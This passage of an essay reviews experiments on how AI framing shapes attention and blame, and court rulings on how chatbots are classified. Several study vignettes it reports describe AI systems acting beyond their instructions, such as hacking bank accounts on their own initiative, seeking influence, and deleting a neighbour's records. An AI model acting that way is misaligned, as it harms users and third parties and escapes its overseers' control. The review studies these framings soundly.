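In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails contained a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others contained expert information and a link to a fact sheet, and others only described the think tank. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

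The emails with a story got 30% more engagement than those that only described the think tank, and about as much as those with expert information. Legislators were as interested in the social and ethical effects of AI as in economic competition, whatever their party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond to either stories or expert information.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement, though they call the stories as persuasive as expert information. An email counted as a success if someone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. A legislator could read about Williams's arrest with interest and then vote against any limit on facial recognition. The paper's title, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the experiment more accurately. In terms of Maas's five stages, the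 emails tested how a problem gets onto the regulatory agenda, not what lawmakers decide to do about it.

The emails varied the kind of information they gave, so they did not test the effect of a metaphor. A story about one man's arrest reports something that happened and gives a legislator a reason to act, whereas calling facial recognition a "digital dragnet" would only give her a way to describe it.

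### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with news headlines rather than metaphors, in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

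Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines on existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. Ratings of immediate harms should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them.

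The second experiment offers some support for the critics. The warnings lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.051 after adjustment for the large number of tests, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The third and largest experiment didn't repeat the result. It found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least within minutes of reading.

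A more serious limitation is that people can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas their time and money are limited. Someone may give both biased hiring software and extinction eight out of ten and still donate all her money to preventing one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes in the first two experiments and asked about AI policies in the second, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

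Survey experiments on newspaper readers can't test much of the distraction argument, because they can't settle what caused companies to invest in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. This requires that the talk caused the investment and that the investment took attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction.

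In their September 2026 review, Freire and colleagues similarly take Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but think it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. For example, a ministry with ten specialists can't assign all ten full-time to both existential risks and immediate harms. There seems to be no direct replication of Hoes and Gilardi's study from 2026, and a study of how institutions spend their time and money would probably add more than another survey.

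Some campaigners worry instead that warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Citing a test of messages on 1,063 people, they say that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. However, a message that mobilises people about jobs may not mobilise them about losing control of AI, so someone who cares mainly about loss of control can't simply switch to a message about jobs.

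### Misuse and misalignment

Hoes and Gilardi's categories only partly match misuse and misalignment. Their existential risks are close to misalignment because they involve AI escaping human control. Their immediate risks include misuse, such as deepfake pornography, but also biased decisions and job losses, which usually involve neither misuse nor misalignment.

No published experiment seems to have described a language model as a parrot, a tool or an agent and then measured whether people prioritized misuse or misalignment. The claim that "tool" makes people think of criminals and "agent" makes them think of rogue systems is therefore based on argument, though a few studies come close to testing it.

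Such an experiment would need to measure both fear of losing control of AI and concern about misuse. Hou and colleagues measured only fear of losing control, and for language models alone they couldn't tell whether human-like wording affected it. They didn't measure concern about misuse, though they did ask, in a question on safety testing, how far tests can prevent people from using a system for harmful purposes.

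In focus groups and interviews, the FrameWorks Institute found that one description changed which danger people talked about. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they read that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are, they seemed reassured and began to discuss it as a technology that people control. The institute also reports that people who see AI as an objective tool tend to blame harm on "bad actors" who use it, and so underestimate the need to regulate the industry. Both observations fit the idea that "tool" directs attention to misuse. But the focus groups had only 36 members in total, and no comparison group discussed AI without reading the description.

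The reassurance was also partly mistaken, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal that nobody intended. The institute wants people to think about bias, so it considers it a success that they stopped talking about AI taking over. Someone who worries about misalignment could cite the same result as an example of a true statement that leads people to dismiss a real danger.

Researchers can also measure attention without giving people a list of dangers. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants named possible harms in their own words, and the researchers sorted these into 17 types. They then calculated the entropy of the answers,

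H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. If everyone names the same type of harm, H is 0, and it rises as the answers spread over more types. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among people who read stories about healthcare AI and 3.70 among people who also discussed them. Answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types would give the same values. In the control group, nearly four fifths of the answers were about worse health, loss of services or privacy. Political harms and violence appeared only among people who had discussed the stories. Some of the difference may come from spending more time on the subject, but it suggests that concrete examples affect which risks come to mind.

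*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to contrasting the dangers of misalignment and malicious use. AI experts were randomly assigned to read one of four texts, including computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment and a *Wired* article about blocking malicious use of AI. But the *Wired* article served as a neutral baseline, and the texts also differ in their arguments and tone.

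To fill the gap, researchers could show three groups the same account of an AI system that manages a company's email, changing only one sentence that compares the system to a parrot, a tool or an agent. A fourth group would read the account without that sentence. Every version would have to state what the system can do without supervision. Otherwise, readers of the "agent" version might learn something that the others didn't.

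Within each group, a third of the readers could also read a news item about a fraudster using the system to write scam emails. Another third could read one about the system deleting unanswered messages after being told to clear a backlog, and the rest would read no news item. The researchers could then compare the effects of the metaphor and the news in one experiment.

Participants would then divide $100 million between stopping criminals from using AI, finding out whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and reducing ordinary errors. A fixed budget forces them to choose among these priorities, which ratings don't do. They could also rate each danger separately, to show whether a metaphor made one danger seem worse or another seem milder. They could then choose between rules such as identity checks for users and safety tests before release, and answer a separate question about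 whom they blame for the fraud or the deleted messages. Having them divide the money again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. Bingaman and colleagues found a difference of 0.17 between sentences with opposite content, so a metaphor alone might well produce 0.1 or less. Detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 for all four descriptions, which is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Testing whether the metaphors work differently alongside each news item would take many more.

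If the usual claims about these metaphors are right, readers of the "tool" version would spend more on stopping criminals, readers of the "agent" version more on unintended goals, and readers of the "parrot" version more on ordinary errors. But if all four groups divided the money the same way and only the news items made a difference, campaigners would do better to put less effort into choosing a metaphor and more into making sure the public hears about both kinds of incident.

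## Experiments on who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

Critics worry that human-like language protects companies, because people who say "the AI decided" may blame the software and forget about the firm that built or deployed it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* applies this argument to policy debates. Freire and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car crash that people blame on the car's poor judgment, although the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or its operators. They also say that researchers still need controlled experiments to measure the effect of such language.

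The worry is that people blame an AI system more when it seems like an agent, and that they then blame the company less. One can be true without the other, because people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide between the system and the company.

As in the experiments on trust, the results depend on whether researchers change the facts of a story or only its wording. So far, changing the facts has affected blame much more than changing the wording.

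### A bank theft by software

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen what happened.

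In the main experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. In the misuse version, a user called Henry Brown told the system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. Participants gave Brown an average blame score of 86.7 and the AI system 47.4. In another version, closer to misalignment, Brown asked the system only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to do so by hacking. Participants blamed the AI system more in this version, giving it an average of 73.7 and Brown 49.7.

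In the last version, Brown only mentioned that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign. The system, which had come to value influence over society, decided by itself to acquire money and to steal it. Participants blamed both about as much (73.2 for the AI system and 49.4 for Brown) as when Brown had asked for money and the system had chosen only how to get it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume that humans keep ultimate control over AI, even when the story gives them little reason to think so.

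These results don't show that calling a system an "agent" makes people blame it, because the versions differed in what the system did. People would also blame an employee more for stealing on his own initiative than for stealing on the boss's orders. The wording varied too. Brown was "a malicious user" in the misuse version, and the AI "took the initiative" in the next one. The word "malicious" may account for some of the 37-point difference in Brown's blame, but the experiment can't show how much.

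### The same act by a person and by a machine

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. In the new stories, the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines the blame scores from these stories with those from the main experiment, so that each row compares a person and an AI system in the same role.

| Role | Blame when a person did it | Blame when an AI system did it |
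|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on another's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the person more than the AI system in every role, by 20 to 40 points, and the difference was largest for following orders. Carro and Lagnado explain this by perceived autonomy, since people may think an AI system has less freedom than a man to refuse to rob a bank. This explanation is reasonable, but participants didn't rate autonomy directly. Some readers may also not have taken the swapped stories seriously, because the AI system in them wanted the money for its own political campaign.

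Earlier findings are mixed on whether people generally blame machines more than humans. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, people often blamed self-driving vehicles more than human drivers, but blamed a farm robot less than a person or company that made the same decision. In healthcare, people blamed machines and humans about equally. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) fits the role-swap results. When a human and an AI system shared moral responsibility as teammates, people attributed more of it to the human, even when they were that human themselves.

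### Adding a developer and taking the system apart

The stories so far mentioned no company, so participants couldn't blame one. In another study of about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story. In the misuse version, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the developer hadn't done adequate security tests, and Brown went grocery shopping while the system was working.

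Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases, with scores of 77.8 and 82.2. In the misuse version, they still blamed Brown the most (87.5) and the AI system the least (49.2). When the system chose to hack the accounts, they blamed the developer the most, then the AI system (68.5) and Brown (36.4). People evidently still blamed the company that released the system even when they saw the system as having chosen the crime.

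Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered the blame on Brown in this second version, from 49.7 to 36.4, but not the blame on the AI system. If that is right, leaving the company out of a news story mainly harms the user. Dividing the AI system into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out, lowered Brown's blame more, to 28.2. The language model received 69.9 and the tool 79.3. The tool's higher score is surprising because, in the story, the language model had directed it to hack the accounts. When Brown himself had ordered the hacking, dividing the system made little difference. He received 92.9, and the two components received just under 50 each.

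These comparisons are imperfect, however, because the story in the main experiment mentioned Brown's political campaign and the stories with a developer or a divided system did not. An earlier experiment by Carro and Lagnado, with 50 participants, used the same misalignment story without the campaign, and Brown's score was 45.0. Brown's score in the divided-system study is still clearly lower than that. In the developer study it is less than nine points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

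### Changing only the description

Small changes in grammar can affect how much readers blame a person. Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about Mrs Smith, who reached for a napkin and set fire to a tablecloth. Compared with people who read that "the candle toppled", those who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team replicated the result in 2022.

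Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, varied the wording of a story about a fictional chatbot called Dr. A.I. In the story, the chatbot recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company was the subject of more of the sentences. Afterwards, 122 students at the University of South Carolina rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

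| Party | Average after the agent version | Average after the instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages are nearly identical, though the company's is slightly higher after the agent version, the opposite of what the critics would expect. Petersen and Almor note that these averages can mislead because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model that accounted for students' self-reported experience with AI. In this model, less experienced students held Dr. A.I. more responsible after the agent version (p = 0.032), but more experienced students did not.

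Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording led students at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the averages. When the effect of wording depends on experience, a statistical model's result for wording alone (here p = 0.036) usually describes people at one level of experience, not the average person. The students were also much alike, and half of them rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. The finding about less experienced readers is worth testing in a larger study, but this study is weak evidence that saying "the AI made an error" leads people to hold companies less responsible.

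Further experiments by Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, found that agent wording could make an AI system seem more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Eye-tracking and other tests suggested that agent wording also made it easier to read sentences in which an AI system is the subject of a human-like verb. Wording may therefore affect how people process a sentence without much changing their views on blame once they have considered the case.

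### An AI system with a dog

Describing an AI system in more elaborate human terms seems to increase the blame placed on it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told some participants about an AI system that had unfairly distributed Covid vaccines at a university or censored important news. For half of them, Joo described the system as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI system's fault at 3.03 with this description and 2.36 without it.

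The fault assigned to the company rose from 5.63 to 6.04, though this could be chance. In another experiment, Joo asked 101 people to divide the responsibility for showing violent videos to a small child. When the system was unnamed, they assigned 5.8% to the system and 29.5% to the company. When it was named Tony and described as liking to play the guitar, the system's share was 10.2% and the company's was 23.2%.

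The method of measurement may explain why the company's blame fell only in the second experiment. If shares must total 100% and the AI system's share rises by four points, the other shares must fall by a total of four points, even if nobody thinks any better of the company. Separate ratings avoid this problem, but they don't force people to divide the blame. The second experiment is also not very strong evidence. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and neither result would have passed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The description of Tony gave him a guitar, but it also told readers that he was aware of his situation and could make intentional decisions, which was new information.

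Research on robots found similar effects much earlier. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) recounts that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when this behaviour had not directly affected the outcome. In Joo's experiments, though, people blamed the AI system much less than the company, however human the system seemed. The company received more than twice as much blame as Tony.

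### Blaming something that cannot pay

Asking people to divide blame into fixed shares is an artificial way to measure how angry they are, but some American juries do divide fault by percentage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a juror wants to assign some of the fault to the AI system, which can't be a defendant or pay damages.

In one experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors and learned three tests for legally relevant fault: the party failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such harm was foreseeable. Each juror judged two of four invented cases in which a victim lost $100,000. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted the business records of a neighbour who shared his server. In another, a novelist sent his unpublished manuscript to an editor, who uploaded it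 to a chatbot. The chatbot's company trained its system on the manuscript, strangers got the chatbot to reproduce long excerpts, and the novelist lost his book deal.

The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Jurors gave it some fault more often in the cases of the manuscript (40%) and the deleted records (37%) than in two cases designed so that the deployer hadn't contributed to the harm. In one of those two, a man damaged his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice, while the AI system's diet plan was safe. Jurors still gave the AI system some fault in about 10% of the answers.

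The jurors explained the AI system's fault quite differently. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the records without checking with anyone, and none to the company, which had not been directly involved. Another gave the system 20% in the manuscript case because it shouldn't have repeated confidential text, but thought the deployer was responsible for teaching it that. The first juror treated the system somewhat like an independent contractor, while the second treated it somewhat like a badly trained apprentice.

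Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, deployer and user. They use the term "blame leakage" for any of the AI system's share that goes to the victim or the user when it might have gone to the deployer. One juror in the manuscript case gave these answers:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
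|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |
| Absolute measure: what the second answer would be without leakage | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Proportional measure: what the second answer would be without leakage | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI system's whole share. Anything that the victim and the user gain between them is leakage:

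L(abs) = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁),

where V and U are the percentages for the victim and the user, and 1 and 2 mark the first and second answers. For this juror, it is (25 − 10) + (45 − 35) = 25 points. That is more than the 15 points the AI system had to begin with, because the juror also took 10 points away from the deployer.

The proportional measure allows everyone's share to grow by the same factor to fill the gap. If *a* is the AI system's original share, the leakage is

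L(prop) = (V₂ − 100V₁ / (100 − *a*)) + (U₂ − 100U₁ / (100 − *a*)).

With *a* = 15, the victim's 10% would grow to 11.8% and the user's 35% to 41.2%. The leakage is then (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points, most of it to the victim. If the law reduced the victim's compensation by his share of the fault, he could recover at most $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had taken over the AI system's share.

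Another juror started with the same numbers and ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. That is 8 points of leakage by the absolute measure but almost none by the proportional one, since these are the original shares scaled up and rounded. Of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, 71 (73%) showed leakage by the absolute measure. Two of the 97 had put all the fault on the AI system and were left out of the proportional measure, which showed leakage in 26 of the other 95 (27%). Nguyen and colleagues ignored changes small enough to be due to rounding.

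The 73% figure depends on who should take over the AI system's share. Nguyen and colleagues say that the deployer might take over all of it if the law treated the system like the deployer's employee or, in some circumstances, like its product, but they don't commit to either view. Someone who sees the system as the user's tool could say that its share should go to the user, and wouldn't call that a leak. The proportional measure doesn't depend on this choice, so 27% is the safer figure for how often jurors clearly turned against the victim or the user.

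Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because people who answer a question twice often change their minds, and the experiment had no control group of jurors who answered twice without hearing that the AI system couldn't bear fault. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by reminding jurors of their earlier answers. Jurors who had assigned the AI system no fault would be a useful comparison, because any shift in their answers must have had a cause other than hearing that it couldn't bear fault.

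### Seeing a mind and finding fault

If human-like language makes people blame AI systems by making the systems seem to have minds, people who see more of a mind in AI should blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves. The correlation between these ratings and the fault jurors assigned to the AI system was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so there may be no link, and its upper end is too low for a strong one. The correlation was nearly the same (0.11) for ratings of AI's capacity to feel pain and pleasure, but two thirds of the jurors said AI had no such capacity, so these ratings varied little.

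Joo found stronger correlations, of 0.36 for mental abilities such as planning and 0.39 for feelings and personality. But Joo's participants rated the mind of the system that had done wrong, whereas the jurors rated the systems they used themselves. Someone who thinks of her own chatbot as little more than a search engine may still believe that another system decided to delete a neighbour's files. She may also decide first that the system was at fault and then infer that it was aware of what it was doing, because fault seems to require awareness. Petersen and Almor's results suggest that general attitudes matter little, since a questionnaire on how readily people see human qualities in animals, machines and nature didn't help to predict how responsible they held Dr. A.I.

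A campaign to persuade people that chatbots have no minds would therefore probably do little to change how they divide blame after an accident, and the details of the accident seem to matter more.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having controlled only part of it. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of Air France flight 447, whose pilots took most of the blame for its crash. Nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification process, so, in Elish's words, "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot". A more recent example is a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's recommendations and is blamed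 for missing a dangerous one.

A moral crumple zone puts the blame on a person near the machine, which is almost the opposite of a company using its AI system as a scapegoat. Both can protect the company. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", which resembles a crumple zone more than a scapegoat, although the user was Amazon's own engineer.

The experiments give some support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. People blamed a human more than an AI system for the same act, and the fault that jurors took away from the AI system often went to the user. Nguyen and colleagues note the resemblance. But the support is limited. In Carro and Lagnado's developer study, Brown had left the system unsupervised, against the developer's expectations, and participants still blamed him less than half as much as the developer. Users take the blame more easily when people don't know what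 the company did wrong.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" differently. It argues that rules which treat AI agents as able to decide or understand create such a zone, because accountability passes to a "non-existent subject". In Elish's examples, a real pilot or driver suffers the consequences, but nobody does if the blame goes to software. The remedy also differs, because an overworked nurse needs protection from unfair blame, while a company that blames its software needs to be held responsible.

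### From mock jurors to real juries

AI systems aren't parties to real cases, so a verdict form can't record that a juror wanted to give one 15% of the fault. In their mock trial, Nguyen and colleagues first let jurors assign fault to the AI system, then asked them to divide it among only the legal persons. This showed where the AI's share of the blame went. The method may also have created some of that blame, since listing "AI system" beside three legal persons encourages people to assign it some.

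The mock jurors were also unlike an ordinary jury. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of 99% or more on the website that recruited them, and they had passed a test in arithmetic and legal reasoning. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. Each juror read a paragraph about the case and decided alone, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers or talking to other jurors. Discussion might reduce the leakage if a juror asked why the novelist should pay for a chatbot's mistake, or increase it if a juror insisted that he should never have emailed the file.

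Real jurors may also respond differently to money. In the last part of the experiment, some of the mock jurors learned about rules with a threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if he bears at least half of the fault. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned about rules without a threshold. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the user's share too. This juror assumed that the deployer had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, which the case description hadn't mentioned.

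By contrast, Eli Best and John Donohue found signs that real juries do take such thresholds into account. Juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in places where he would then get nothing than in places where the law only deducts his share. These places may differ in other ways, but real jurors have a stronger reason to care, because they decide whether an actual person in the courtroom gets money.

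Nguyen and colleagues cite the rarity of such changes in support of a new rule for cases where a deployer and a user have both been careless with generative AI. The victim could collect the full damages, minus the victim's own share of the fault, from either of them. This would help if jurors moved the AI system's fault to a user who had no money, but not if they moved it to the victim, and 23 of the 97 answers moved it to the victim alone by the absolute measure. The proposal also depends on real jurors responding to thresholds as little as the mock jurors did, which Best and Donohue's findings put in some doubt.

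The four cases leave out a very common situation, in which the user is also the victim. In the earlier example of the savings bond, Martin both wrote "do whatever you think best" and lost $1,900. Any blame that shifted from the credit union's assistant to the user or the victim would therefore fall on him. In Petersen and Almor's study, the patients who followed a chatbot's advice were also both user and victim, and students rated their responsibility at an average of 42 out of 100.

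The mock verdicts are therefore better evidence of which way blame shifts than of how much a real jury would shift it. They also provide little evidence about the many disputes that never reach a jury because the parties settle or a judge decides the case. A judge has to give reasons, which may depend on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product, a speaker or part of a company's website.

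## How courts have classified chatbots and their output

Many legal rules apply only to certain kinds of things or people. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, but a novelist usually isn't liable for what a reader does after reading the book. Most of these rules predate language models, so judges have to decide what a chatbot most resembles before they know which rules apply.

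*AI is Like…* gives several reasons why judges rely on analogy. Stretching an old rule is often easier and cheaper than making a new one, and judges who disagree about the purpose of the law can still agree that a new case resembles an old one. Judges, like other people, also tend to see a new thing as a version of something they know. In the 2000s, American courts compared search engines to newspaper editors in cases about censorship. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and these comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether the weapons are legal.

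Readers can check whether a comparison produced a ruling or only described it by asking whether the judge would have reached the same result using the losing side's comparison.

### Part of an airline's website

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said this was wrong, and Moffatt claimed the difference of $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

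Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is therefore the tribunal's, although it is famously attributed to the airline. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, points out that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had programmed it.

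Rivers called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and ruled for Moffatt in February 2024, finding negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money as a result.

The website comparison had very little effect on the outcome. If Rivers had compared the chatbot to a call-centre employee, Air Canada would still have lost, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. The chatbot could have been liable in the airline's place only if it had legal duties of its own, and no law gave it any. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

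### A newspaper, a gossip and a research tool

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it couldn't open the link. After further requests, it described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

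OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog". Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, called ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story while admitting that it may not be true. The brief also called it a research tool, which nobody expects to produce fiction. The comparisons address different objections, since a gossip can't escape liability by adding a disclaimer, and a person who consults a research tool has good reason to believe it. But the first comparison weakens the second, because sensible people doubt gossip.

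Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts" (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). In May 2025 the court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have understood the answers that way. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, had received fictional answers before, and found out the truth within about an hour and a half. Walters had pointed to testimony in which Riehl called the answers "very convincing" and said he began to suspect Walters.

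The court ruled against Walters on two further grounds. He hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with "actual malice", which public figures must prove. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. Reckless disregard sounds much like what the Glasgow philosophers call bullshit. But proving that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth wouldn't have been enough, because the test concerns the state of mind of the people at OpenAI, and Walters had not rebutted expert evidence that they had worked hard to reduce errors. Walters replied that they knew ChatGPT invented things and offered it to the public anyway. The court answered that his argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

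None of the comparisons decided the case, since a plaintiff without damages would also have lost to a person who spread the same claim. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the suit was so weak that it offers only limited guidance on other cases. The court's reliance on warnings could matter more in a stronger case. For example, a landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant and reads about an invented conviction may have seen the same warnings as Riehl, but wouldn't have a contact like Riehl's friend at the foundation who could check the claim.

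### A search engine or an author

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection doesn't cover an "information content provider", meaning any person or entity at least partly responsible for creating or developing the material. Maas predicted that a chatbot's maker might keep some protection if courts compared the chatbot to a search engine, and lose it if they saw the chatbot as producing new content.

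Chatbots both repeat other people's statements and generate their own. A chatbot that repeats a stranger's review of a plumber word for word is working like a search engine. If it adds a criminal conviction that the review never mentioned, the plumber has no third party to sue over that claim. A court could therefore apply Section 230 to one sentence of an answer and not to the next.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes the chatbot as the information content provider and "the speaker", and reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks that chatbot companies fall outside its protection. Calling the chatbot the speaker is a risky way to reach that conclusion, though. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what *another* provider says, so a company might agree that the chatbot is the speaker and claim only to host it. This would be a more sophisticated version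 of the argument Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The better argument is that software is not a "person or entity", so the company must be the provider.

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California ruled differently in two cases about Facebook advertisements for fraudulent share schemes, based on what Meta's software had allegedly done. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text and produced some of the images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The scammers had supplied the inspiration, he wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg considered those tools neutral and dismissed the case.

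The same judge therefore treated Meta as a possible author in one case and a distributor in the other on the same day. This classification determined whether Section 230 protected Meta, and it depended on a factual allegation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed *Bouck*, call its conclusion about AI-generated content unprecedented.

Seeborg then dismissed the investors' case in June, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. If Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a federal law bars suits of that type under state law. Helping to write the advertisements would therefore deprive Meta of its Section 230 defence but give it a different one. Another judge followed him in two similar cases in July.

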